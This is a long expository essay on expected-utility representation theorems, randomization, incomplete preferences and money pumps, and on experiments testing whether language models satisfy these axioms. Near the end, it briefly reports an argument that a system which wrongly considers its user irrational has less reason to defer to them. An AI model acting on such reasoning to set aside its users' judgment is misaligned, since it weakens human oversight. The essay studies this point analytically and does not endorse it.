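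A common objection from outside this discussion is that the theory ignores causes. Jeffrey's original rule was to choose the act with the highest utility as a proposition, so an act can score well merely because it indicates a good outcome, even if it doesn't cause it. The post separates the framework from this rule. Joyce (1999) supports that separation with a Bolker-style theorem for causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause.

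### States built from the agent's own descriptions

Savage's theory and Gaifman and Liu's both begin with a list of states and outcomes, but real choices seldom come with one. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, begin instead with short programs, such as "if the noon price is below $600, buy 100 shares, else buy none". They build these from a finite list of basic actions and a finite list of *tests*, which are statements that are true or false. If the agent's preferences among the programs satisfy their axioms, there are states, outcomes, a probability and a utility function for which the agent maximizes expected utility. The agent has to rank an omelet that appears by miracle only if its own actions and tests can describe one.

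Two descriptions of the same event can count as different tests if the agent treats them differently. This suits a system that responds to wording. For example, Buchanan and Foster's estimate of one model's risk aversion changed greatly when the same figures appeared in a table. On this approach, the model might treat the two prompts as different problems and still maximize expected utility.

An analyst who can redefine the states after seeing an agent's choices will hardly ever find an inconsistency. Blume and colleagues cite a result by Konrad Grabiszewski about finite decision problems. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and respect a basic form of dominance, some choice of states and outcomes always makes the agent an expected utility maximizer. More than one set of states, outcomes and probabilities can also fit the same preferences. An earlier version of the paper, *Constructive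 Decision Theory* (2009), obtains one utility function for all states, but only by assuming that there is a best and a worst outcome, and that each other outcome is as good as some random mixture of these two, with the same mixture in every state.

*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) allows the lists of states and outcomes to change. In one example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant hasn't thought of a tsunami. When an agent becomes aware of something new, Dietrich's axioms imply that the probabilities of unaffected events keep their proportions. If someone gives rain 60 percent and fair weather 40 percent, then thinks of snow and gives it 20 percent, the probability of rain should drop to 48 percent and that of fair weather to 32 percent. The utilities of unaffected outcomes may change only in scale and zero point. A third rule requires enough probabilities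 to stay fixed across contexts.

Dietrich's theory can have a finite number of states, but within each context the agent must still rank every function from its current states to its current outcomes. The cook's problem therefore arises again whenever an outcome can occur in only some of the states he has in mind. For language models, the most useful part may be the rule about proportions, because it limits which differences between prompts an analyst can attribute to a change in awareness. If a model gives rain and fair weather odds of 3 to 2, and the odds become even when a new prompt only adds the possibility of snow, a change in awareness can't explain the difference.

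## Random devices independent of the state of the world

Savage assumed endlessly divisible states because his agent starts with no numerical probabilities. Anscombe and Aumann let the agent start with some, such as the odds of a roulette wheel. An analyst can then measure how likely the agent thinks rain is by comparing its bets on rain with its bets on the wheel, and two states, rain and no rain, are enough. This method requires the agent to accept several assumptions about the wheel and how it relates to the weather.

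### The Anscombe–Aumann construction

In this construction, an act gives a lottery in each state. An ordinary act is the special case in which every lottery has one certain outcome. The bread distributor's order of 800 loaves, for example, brings $19 in rain and $24 in fair weather. Any two acts *f* and *g* also have a mixture α*f* + (1 − α)*g* for every probability α, which gives the lottery α*f*(*s*) + (1 − α)*g*(*s*) in each state *s*. An even mixture of ordering 700 loaves and ordering 900 gives even odds of $21 or $17 in rain, and even odds of $21 or $26.50 in fair weather.

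Most economists now use a version that Peter Fishburn published in 1970. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, set out its five axioms for a finite set of states. The first three are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms applied to acts, with completeness and transitivity counted as one. Independence, for example, now means that mixing two acts with the same third act doesn't change their ranking. The other two are:

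- Monotonicity: if the lottery from *f* is at least as good as the lottery from *g* in every state, then *f* is at least as good as *g*.
- Non-triviality: the agent strictly prefers some act to another.

All five axioms hold if and only if there are a probability P for the states and a utility function for the outcomes such that the agent ranks acts by

V(*f*) = Σₛ P(*s*) × EU(*f*(*s*)),

where EU is the expected utility of a lottery. There is only one such probability, and the utility function is unique up to its scale and zero point.

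Under the first three axioms, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. The agent ranks lotteries without reference to a state by comparing constant acts, which give the same lottery in every state. Monotonicity requires that ranking to hold within each state, so it must be the same in rain and in fair weather.

The distributor's case illustrates the proof. If his utility is linear in dollars, and $17 has a utility of 0 and $26.50 a utility of 1, then $19 has a utility of about 0.21 and $24 about 0.74. The rain bet pays $26.50 in rain and $17 otherwise, and the fair-weather bet does the reverse. His probability of rain is the chance *p* at which he is indifferent between the rain bet and a spin of the wheel that pays $26.50 with chance *p* and $17 otherwise, whatever the weather. The fair-weather bet gives his probability of fair weather in the same way. An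 even mixture of the two bets gives an even chance of $26.50 in either weather, so it has a utility of 0.5, and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Now take the order of 800 loaves. Monotonicity lets us replace its $19 with a 21 percent chance of $26.50, and its $24 with a 74 percent chance, with $17 as the alternative each time. The resulting act is the same as a lottery with a 21 percent chance of the rain bet, a 74 percent chance of the fair-weather bet and a 5 percent chance of a flat $17. Its value is therefore 0.21*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*), which is the expected utility of the order. JonahS (2014), in *"A Definition of Subjective Probability" by Anscombe and Aumann*, considers this switch, from a lottery within each state to a lottery over bets, the subtlest step and the core of the theorem. (If the utilities add up to more than 1, the analyst first shrinks them by mixing the act with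 a flat $17.)

The wheel removes the need for P6, but it makes the problem of impossible acts worse. *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1997) describes a bettor at a three-horse race who can stake $1 on the first horse, stake $1 on the second, or not bet. The possible net results are $9, $1, $0 and −$1. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem requires all 64 ways of assigning these results to the horses, but 61 of them are unavailable to the bettor, including acts that win whichever horse comes first. (The paper's figures, 81 and 78, come from calculating 3⁴ instead of 4³.) The theorem also requires every way of assigning lotteries over these results to the horses. The wheel also doesn't separate beliefs from desires. The woman whose husband may recover could value each dollar three times as much if he recovered and still satisfy all five axioms,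 and the theorem would then give a probability that doesn't match her belief.

### What the agent must accept about the device

The agent must first accept the stated chances. If the wheel is described as giving $26.50 with a chance of 21 percent, the agent must assign that outcome a probability of 21 percent and not suspect that the wheel favors certain numbers.

The agent must also regard the device as independent of the state. Suppose the chance of rain is 50 percent, and a coin lands heads on 80 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry ones, so that it is fair overall. If the distributor tosses it the evening before and orders 700 loaves on heads and 900 on tails, his expected profit is $22.80, compared with about $21.38 using an independent fair coin and $21.75 from his best fixed order, 900 loaves. Tossing the first coin is valuable because the result helps predict the weather, so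 his preference for tossing it wouldn't measure what the theorem needs.

Bastianello and Vergopoulos turn this requirement into axioms by having the agent bet on the race and the wheel together. The axioms imply that an agent indifferent between two bets on the wheel must remain indifferent if both pay only when a particular horse wins. A researcher could test a language model for this. If the model considers "$100 if the die shows 1 or 2" and "$100 if it shows 5 or 6" equally good, it should still consider them equally good when both pay only if it rains.

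The last requirement, which Anscombe and Aumann assumed in their 1963 paper, is that it doesn't matter whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Fishburn's version has no such axiom, because its acts don't specify when the wheel spins. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues argue in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (2013) that the timing makes no difference if the agent is committed to whatever the device selects.

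Saito (2011) disagrees in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, using an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. People are typically indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, but would rather bet on a fair coin for the same prize. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*, and it violates independence. If the two bets are equally good, independence implies that an even mixture of them is no better than either. But the mixture gives an even chance of winning whichever color is drawn, just as the coin does.

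Howard Raiffa replied in 1961 that such a person could toss a coin to decide which color to bet on, and so have an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Saito objects that after the toss, the person holds a bet on one color and faces the same unknown urn as before. If the coin is tossed after the draw instead, the chance of winning is even whichever color was drawn. In an experiment by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler, 35 people preferred to have the late toss. Of these, 17 were indifferent to the early toss, and the others were split between liking and disliking it. Of 14 people indifferent to the late toss, 12 were also indifferent to the early one, as expected utility theory predicts. So the assumption about timing is substantial for people who dislike ambiguity.

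Sarin and Wakker dispense with the assumptions about timing and independence. Their acts give definite outcomes, and the agent compares these acts with separate roulette lotteries, so no lottery occurs inside a state. The agent's preferences over the lotteries must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The agent must also match horses to sections of the wheel consistently. If a bet on the first horse is as good as a bet on one section, and a bet on the second horse is as good as a bet on another, then a bet that either horse wins must be as good as a bet on the two sections together. Finally, any act must be as good as the lottery that gives the same prizes on the matching sections. In the example of the three horses, this requires only six imaginary acts besides the lotteries. Sarin and Wakker anticipate the complaint that these axioms come very close to assuming the conclusion, and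 they offer an alternative based on dominance. With a language model, their version has the practical advantage of short questions, such as whether $100 if it rains is better than a 60 percent chance of $100.

### Suppes's single coin

Instead of a wheel, Suppes's 1956 theory requires only one chance event, such as a single toss, that the agent considers fair and independent of the state. Suppes writes (*f*, *g*) for an act *f* on heads and an act *g* on tails. His axiom A.3 requires the agent to be indifferent between (*f*, *g*) and (*g*, *f*). An agent that preferred *f* to *g* and thought heads more likely than tails would violate this axiom, because it would prefer (*f*, *g*). The agent doesn't have to believe that repeated tosses are fair, and the axioms use no probability other than one half.

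A toss between two acts isn't an act in this theory, so the agent can't mix it with anything else. This is why the theory needs A.11, the demanding axiom about halfway acts. In Anscombe and Aumann's theory, the distributor gets the equivalent of his missing halfway act automatically, by mixing the orders of 700 and 900 loaves. Suppes wrote that once we allow repeated tosses of a fair coin, we can introduce every probability of the form *k*/2ⁿ directly and drop the strong structure axioms about the number of states or acts.

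Savage had instead used repeated tosses to divide the states. With ten tosses, rain and fair weather become 2,048 states, such as "rain, and this particular sequence of heads and tails". Suppes thought it misleading to build the states around a coin if the agent doesn't believe that tossing it affects the weather. His objection seems right about the distributor's problem, which concerns the weather and would be the same if the distributor owned no coin, but it is weaker against the mathematics. Bastianello and Vergopoulos also combine the device with the state, but they keep the two parts separate and make their independence part of the axioms.

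A.3 would be easy to test on a language model by asking it to choose between "release the update on heads, wait on tails" and the reverse. Models often favor an option because of its position, so the researcher would need to vary the order of the two plans in the prompt.

### Evaluating random options and making random choices

None of these theorems requires an agent to toss a coin. Battigalli and colleagues stress that a randomized option only has to be conceivable, and that it is easier to conceive of tossing a coin to decide where to break an egg than of getting a good omelet from a rotten egg. A language model that gives the same answer every time could satisfy all five axioms, provided its answers rank options with stated odds consistently. Variation in a model's answers from one sample to the next doesn't help it satisfy the axioms, because they concern how it ranks lotteries. An expected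 utility maximizer never does better by randomizing, since a mixture can't be worth more than the best of its parts.

Random choice matters in a different argument for probabilities that starts from avoiding dominated options. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) judged a statistical procedure by its risk, its expected loss in each possible state. A *Bayes solution* is a procedure that minimizes average risk for some probability over the states. Wald proved that under weak conditions, for any procedure that isn't a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well in every state. Such results are called complete class theorems. The LessWrong post *Complete Class* presents them as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms or arguments about bets that guarantee a loss.

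The following options show why randomization is essential. The numbers are utilities.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Even mixture of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, because each does worse than C in one state. But no probability makes C the best option. If state 1 has probability *p*, A is worth *p* and B is worth 1 − *p*, so at least one of them is always worth 0.5 or more, which is better than C. An agent limited to A, B and C could therefore choose C and avoid dominated options without maximizing expected utility. If the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, C becomes dominated, because the toss has higher expected utility than C in both states.

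The general proof is geometric. Each option is a point whose coordinates are its utilities in state 1 and state 2. Mixtures fill in the lines between the points and the area inside them. If no point in this shape dominates a given option, a line through that option separates the shape from all the points that would dominate it, and the slope of the line gives a probability for which the option is best. If C were worth 0.6 in both states, it would be best for any *p* between 0.4 and 0.6. Without mixtures, there are only three isolated points, and there may be no such line. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* extends the theorem to any problem in which losses have a lower limit, by allowing both the probabilities and the randomization to be finitely additive.

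Suppose the reward is in one of two corners, and the grid system gets 1 for going to the right corner, 0 for going to the wrong one, and 0.4 for taking an exit. If its policy is a table with one move per cell, no other table does better than the exit in both states. Avoiding dominated policies would therefore not commit the system to any probability about where the reward is. Training to maximize average reward would still discourage taking the exit, because always heading for the more frequent corner gets at least 0.5 on average. But this pressure comes from how often the reward is in each corner during training, not from dominance.

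The comparison between C and the coin also depends on the assumption about timing, since the agent tosses the coin before it learns the state and then has to accept A or B. Saito proposes a rule that gives weight δ to the prospects before the toss and 1 − δ to the bet the agent will hold afterward. For an agent that judges every uncertain bet by its worst state, A and B are each worth 0, the toss is worth 0.5δ, and C is worth 0.4. The agent prefers the toss to C only if δ is above 0.8.

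### Tests of random choice in language models

Language models generate text by random sampling, which might make it easy for them to carry out a mixture. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether six models could do so, three with open weights and three proprietary. In the simpler of two tasks, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. Foster used nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent, started a new conversation for each decision, and varied the letters and their order. Each open-weight model gave 480 replies per probability, and each proprietary model gave 120.

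Without a random device, the models almost always chose the more likely letter. When the probabilities were unequal and the models could reason, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 did so every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. In another version, each model made ten decisions in a row, with its earlier choices shown. At even odds, most models came close to an even split by alternating. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences had exactly five of each letter, whereas independent tosses would produce about 12 such sequences.

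Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. They used it in nearly every decision, and their errors fell to about the level expected from chance alone (2.5 points for the proprietary models and 1.3 for the others).

The second task was asymmetric matching pennies, a game in which the Row player wants to match the Column player and Column wants to avoid a match. With a base prize of $10, the payoffs to Row and Column are as follows.

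| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $10*k*, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

Foster set *k* at 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, Row must play Top half the time whatever *k* is, because otherwise Column could profit from the pattern. Column must play Left with probability 1/*k*. Without the tool, the models playing Row instead responded strongly to their own prize. When *k* was 8, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, similar to the 96 percent of people who did so in an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Foster measured this response as a slope, which would be zero in equilibrium. It was between 0.33 and 0.36 for all six models. A slope of 0.35 means that raising *k* from 2 to 8 makes Top about 49 percentage points more frequent.

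| Model | Error on stated odds, no tool | Error on stated odds, with tool | Row's slope in the game, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 17.63 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 18.37 | 1.37 | 0.15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.74 | 1.04 | 0.02 |

Gemma 4 hardly changed in the game because it seldom used the tool when it mattered. It drew a number in 98 percent of decisions when *k* was 2, but in only 7 percent when *k* was 4 or 8. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. Even when the models had the tool, an opponent who learned the habits of Gemma 4, Gemini, Qwen3.8 or Nemotron could earn roughly 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff. For Haiku and Luna,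 the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

The game results are weak evidence against expected utility. When *k* is 8, Top is the better choice for Row whenever Column plays Left more than one time in eight. Luna, for example, played Left 23.1 percent of the time as Column, so a model that always picks Top against such an opponent could be maximizing its expected payoff. The simpler task is more informative about the complete class theorem, because the model only had to carry out a mixture it was given. Judged by that task, a model has little access to the coin that beats option C unless it has a random device, and even then it may not use the nearly perfect access the device provides.

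### Tests of how language models evaluate chances

The representation theorems depend on evaluation, and the evidence on evaluation is more favorable when the prompt states the odds. In *Sparks of Rationality*, which also tests the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure sum and a gamble. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3 (4B) switched sharply from one to the other around the point where their expected values were equal, and its choices implied almost no distortion of the stated probabilities. But when a prompt asked the model to act as if it felt fear, it almost never gambled.

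The same study offered models an Ellsberg choice. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and another held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing red from the chosen urn would win a prize, such as $30. Most models chose the urn with the known ratio nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Tak and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 (7B) was mostly following the order of the options, which made it look neutral between the urns.

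This test can't establish that the models are ambiguity averse, which would violate independence and mean that Anscombe and Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. A model that maximizes expected utility could also choose the known urn, either because it thinks the unknown urn probably has fewer red balls or because it considers the urns equally good and breaks ties in favor of familiar odds. To rule out the first explanation, a researcher could also offer the bet on black, since red and black can't both have a probability below one half. To rule out the second, the researcher could raise the prize on the unknown urn to $31, because a model that was only breaking a tie would then switch.

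An agent can also learn chances from experience instead of a description. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles. Some prompts stated the odds, such as a 70 percent chance of $100. Others gave a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. The study compared the models' choices with those of 360 people and of an agent that always maximizes expected payoff.

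The leading reasoning models in the study, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved much like the expected-payoff maximizer, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For the leading conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5. Replacing the stated odds with histories moved all of these models further from the maximizer, the conversational ones much more. One fitted measure of how reliably a model picks the option it values more, on a scale capped at 1,000, fell from 181 to 11 for DeepSeek-Chat when the gambles involved gains. For DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 832 to 1,000. Most smaller open-weight reasoning models also showed large gaps between their choices with stated odds and with histories. People, by contrast, came closer to maximizing expected payoff when they saw histories.

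These comparisons rest on only three pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues warn against treating the fitted numbers as precise. A short history can also misrepresent the odds. In their illustration, a 70 percent chance of $100 appears as 15 wins in 20 trials, so a model that inferred 75 percent would have read the history correctly. Some of the gap could therefore come from sampling error. Many models did come closer to maximizing expected payoff with 100 outcomes than with 20.

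An analyst who wants to measure a language model's beliefs can avoid this difficulty by using a device with stated odds. The analyst can't do this with the grid system. If its floor is slippery and "up" sometimes moves it to the right, training can adapt its policy to how often this happens, but none of its 25 inputs can be used to state the odds of a new device.

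## Preferences that compare every pair of options

The completeness axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires an agent to have a ranking for every pair of options. A language model may handle stated odds well and still have no ranking for some pairs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about the axiom themselves, as Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*.

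The theorem's proof relies on completeness to match each outcome with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes. As the chance of the best outcome rises from 0 to 1, an agent with complete preferences switches from preferring the outcome to preferring the gamble at a single point. An agent with incomplete preferences may be unable to rank the two over a range of chances, and then the outcome has no single utility.

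### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that persists when one option improves slightly. *There are no coherence theorems* illustrates indifference with two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. An agent indifferent between the pots will prefer whichever one gains an eleventh bill. The paper's example of a preferential gap is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where an agent may remain just as undecided after a dollar is added to the egg.

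Philosophers call this the small-improvement test, and it relies on transitivity. If A and B are equally good and A+ is better than A, then A+ must be better than B. So an agent that prefers A+ to A but doesn't prefer A+ to B can't be indifferent between A and B.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies the test to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. A slightly larger contribution to the war wouldn't settle his choice. Wang argues that knowing exactly how each option would turn out wouldn't settle it either, because his difficulty is how to weigh the two values. A minority of philosophers hold instead that such choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better.

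An agent with two utilities, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car, can easily have a preference gap. Suppose the agent ranks one option at least as high as another only when the first does at least as well on both utilities. Let A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and A+ = (1.1, 0).

| Comparison | First utility | Second utility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A is higher | B is higher | No preference |
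| A+ and A | A+ is higher | Equal | A+ is better |
| A+ and B | A+ is higher | B is higher | No preference |

An analyst could define preference as whatever the agent takes when it must choose between two options. Completeness then holds automatically, because a policy always has some output, but transitivity can fail. Suppose the agent happens to take A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. None of these choices goes against the preferences in the table, yet under the analyst's definition they form a cycle. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, whether the agent's preferences are described as incomplete or as intransitive.

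Limited precision can also produce the same test result as a gap. For example, a system might have one utility scale but register only differences greater than 1. If A is at 0, B at 0.6 and A+ at 1.2, the system prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. A larger improvement distinguishes the two cases. On the single scale, raising A by more than 2 must put it more than 1 above B, whereas in the two-utility example no increase in the first utility alone is enough to make the system prefer A to B.

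### The money pump against incomplete preferences

The usual argument for completeness is a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Johan Gustafsson discussed in a 2022 book. With the options above, it has two steps:

- Node 1: the agent has A+ and may keep it or trade it for B. It has no preference, so it might trade.
- Node 2: the agent has B and may keep it or trade it for A. Again it has no preference, so it might trade.

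If the agent trades twice, it ends up with A when it could have kept A+, which it prefers, even though it knew about both offers from the start.

This pump is weaker than the one against circular preferences, in which the agent prefers each trade to keeping what it has. Here the agent's preferences permit the loss but don't require it, since keeping what it has at either node is equally permissible. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, which removes even the chance of a loss. Under this policy, an agent that gives up A+ at node 1 keeps B at node 2, because A is worse than A+.

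The post shows that the policy never forces the agent to choose against its own preferences, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy ruled out B at node 2 because B was worse than A+, leaving the agent with A, which it liked even less than B. By transitivity, A would also be worse than A+, so an agent that foresaw this would have kept A+ at node 1 and never reached node 2. If the agent can't foresee the offers, the post argues, a loss shows a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability and needn't indicate a defect in its preferences.

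Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the money pump for completeness fails, those arguments don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

The policy also requires memory, which some trained systems lack. At node 2, an agent that has given up A+ must refuse a trade that it could accept if it had started with B. A grid system whose only input is its current cell can't make that distinction. A language-model agent can, as long as the earlier offer is still in its context, but it may lose track of the offer in a new conversation. A system without memory can still avoid the loss with a cruder rule, such as never trading unless the new option is better, but its choices then depend on which option it started with.

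### Arguments that capable agents will act as if complete

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, asks only whether expected utility theory can model an advanced system's behavior, whatever happens inside the system. On this approach, preferences are just dispositions to choose. In a footnote, Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds for this purpose, though it may not show that the system actually decides by maximizing expected utility. The footnote doesn't develop the point.

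The policy of never choosing something worse than a rejected option gives Bales's suspicion some support. If an agent trades A+ for B and then refuses A, its choices fit a complete ranking with B at the top and A at the bottom. The incompleteness becomes visible only when we compare separate sequences. If the agent sometimes trades A+ for B, sometimes trades B for A when it starts with B, and always picks A+ over A, no complete and transitive ranking fits all three choices. So completeness may be a reasonable assumption for one long sequence of decisions but a poor one for a system that starts afresh thousands of times a day, as language models do.

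John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences gains by completing them. They treat such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over changes. The subagents can do better by making deals in advance about the situations the agent might face.

| | Keep | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
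| Situation 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

In each situation, one committee member would veto the swap. But a plan to swap in both situations triples each member's average utility, so both members should accept it beforehand. An agent that follows the plan acts as if it had a single utility function, such as the sum of the two. If the agent can also randomize among plans, any plan that no other plan beats on average maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities, by the same geometry as in the complete class theorem.

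This argument is harder to resist than the money pump. The agent will have no preference against swapping when the time comes, so it can carry out the deal without binding itself to anything it will later dislike. This lack of preference is the same gap that let it avoid the pump.

This conclusion has limits. The agent has to foresee the situations and assign them probabilities, and the gain doesn't determine a single set of weights. In the example, the agent would make both swaps with any weight between 1/4 and 3/4 on the first utility and the rest on the second. It can leave open any comparison that no deal involves. The argument also assumes that someone carries out the planning. A designer who trains a system on a single reward that adds speed and safety together has already fixed the weights.

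### Utilities that survive without completeness

Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) shows that an agent whose preferences are incomplete can still have a utility function, provided those preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. Whenever the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, X has the higher expected utility, and whenever it is indifferent, the two have equal expected utility. The converse doesn't hold, because X can have the higher expected utility even when the agent neither prefers one lottery to the other nor is indifferent between them.

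In the example, one such function is the sum of the two utilities, which gives A and B a value of 1 and A+ a value of 1.1. Another weights the first utility by 0.3 and the second by 0.7, which gives A 0.3, A+ 0.33 and B 0.7. Both functions correctly rank A+ above A, but they rank A+ and B in opposite orders. An analyst who knew only one of them would predict a preference that the agent doesn't have.

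Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok obtained a two-way result in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004) by using a set of utility functions. Under transitivity, independence and continuity, there is a set U such that

X is at least as good as Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every *u* in U,

where EU is the expected utility calculated with *u*. If two members of the set disagree about which lottery is better, the agent has a gap.

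For finitely many outcomes, the proof is geometric. It treats each lottery as a list of probabilities and compares X with Y by subtracting Y's list from X's. Independence implies that only the direction of this difference matters, and that combining two improvements gives another improvement. The improvements therefore form a cone, and continuity makes the cone include its boundary. Any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces, each of which corresponds to a utility function. If preferences are complete and the agent isn't indifferent to everything, the cone is itself a half-space, so one utility function is enough.

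An agent with a set of utilities needn't have a gap at every trade-off. Wang notes that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both appear on a list of *Pareto optimal* options, those that no other option matches on every objective and beats on at least one. But people find that choice easy. Suppose U contains every weighted sum that gives the first utility a weight between 1/4 and 3/4. The agent then prefers (100, 0) to (0, 1), because even when the first utility has a weight of only 1/4, the sums are 25 and 0.75. It still has a gap between A and B, but it prefers A once the 1 in A rises above 3.

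With the same set, the step in the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof that finds a matching gamble does not give B a single utility. Let the best outcome be (1, 1) and the worst (0, 0), and consider gambles between the two. The agent prefers B if the chance of the best outcome is below 25 percent and prefers the gamble if the chance is above 75 percent. In between, it has no preference, so B has a range of utilities from 0.25 to 0.75.

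Such a representation predicts less than a single utility function. It rules out choosing an option that every function in the set ranks below an available alternative, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do when the functions disagree. It also keeps the other richness assumptions, since the agent must still have stable attitudes toward lotteries at every probability.

Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify gaps because they are built as optimizers. A planner that adds up weighted objectives gives every option a number, so any two options are comparable. A planner that lists the Pareto optimal options will list both A and B whether they are equally good or incomparable. This is right about the objective such a system computes, but a trained policy's preferences can differ from its training objective. Wang also accepts that the argument doesn't apply directly to language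 models, which can be asked to consider several objectives and can describe a choice as hard.

### The four-axiom test of language models

Tak and colleagues tested language models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They scored each axiom by the share of cases in which a model's answers satisfied it.

- Completeness: the researchers asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow. The permitted answers were "A", "B" and "Indifferent". A refusal to compare the options counted as a violation, and so did an answer that changed with the order.
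- Transitivity: they asked about all three pairs in a set of three options and looked for cycles. One set compared telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result.
- Continuity: they offered $20 for certain against a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points. A model passed if it switched only once.
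- Independence: they checked whether a preference for $30 over $20 survived when each became a 67 percent chance, with $10 otherwise.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across model families. Prompts or internal changes that induced an emotion lowered the scores modestly, and stronger ones lowered them more. *Revealed Rationality* summarizes the study as showing widespread violations that diminish as models spend more tokens on reasoning. Tak and colleagues conclude that using non-reasoning models in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

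The prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, so those two scores measure how well a model pursues a stated goal. A model with no preferences of its own about money could do well on both. The completeness and transitivity questions didn't always include such a goal, so they come closer to testing the model's own ranking.

However, the completeness score can be wrong in both directions, so it isn't equivalent to a small-improvement test. A model that is indifferent between two options may pick whichever comes first, so its answers change with the order and count as violations, even though indifference is compatible with completeness. A model with a preference gap between two options may always choose the same one, perhaps money today, and pass.

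A model can also answer "Indifferent" without having judged the options equal. In one response that Tak and colleagues print, the model reasoned that it couldn't compare $100 today with $105 tomorrow without knowing the interest rate, and then answered "Indifferent". In another, the model reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" between $20 and $30 because it couldn't receive money, but its final answer was the $30.

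A small-improvement test would add a follow-up question. If a model answers "Indifferent" when offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow, the researcher would raise the first sum to $101. A model that was truly indifferent should now prefer the money today. If it still has no preference, but prefers $101 today to $100 today, its preferences have either a gap or limited precision, and larger sums would help to show which. Stating the interest rate would show whether the model just lacked information.

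Another part of the study used a similar design. The researchers offered a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, and varied the amounts and the delay. For most models, including several that reasoned first, the fitted chance of waiting didn't consistently rise with the extra payment and fall with the delay. Qwen3 (8B) was the clearest exception, requiring larger payments for longer delays. The irregular results are better evidence of unstable answers than of a gap. A gap could explain why extra money sometimes failed to change the choice, but it gives an agent no reason to become less willing to wait when the later payment grows.

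### How forced choices in training data hide gaps

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. A person picks the better of two responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict these picks by giving each response a score. As Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the person usually can't answer that the responses are incomparable. They prove that someone in this position will look irrational to the learner, because a person who must choose between incomparable options may choose differently the next time. In their setting, a system that mistakenly considers its user irrational has less reason to defer to them.

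The standard Bradley–Terry model shows what happens to the gap. It assumes that people pick response *x* over response *y* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))),

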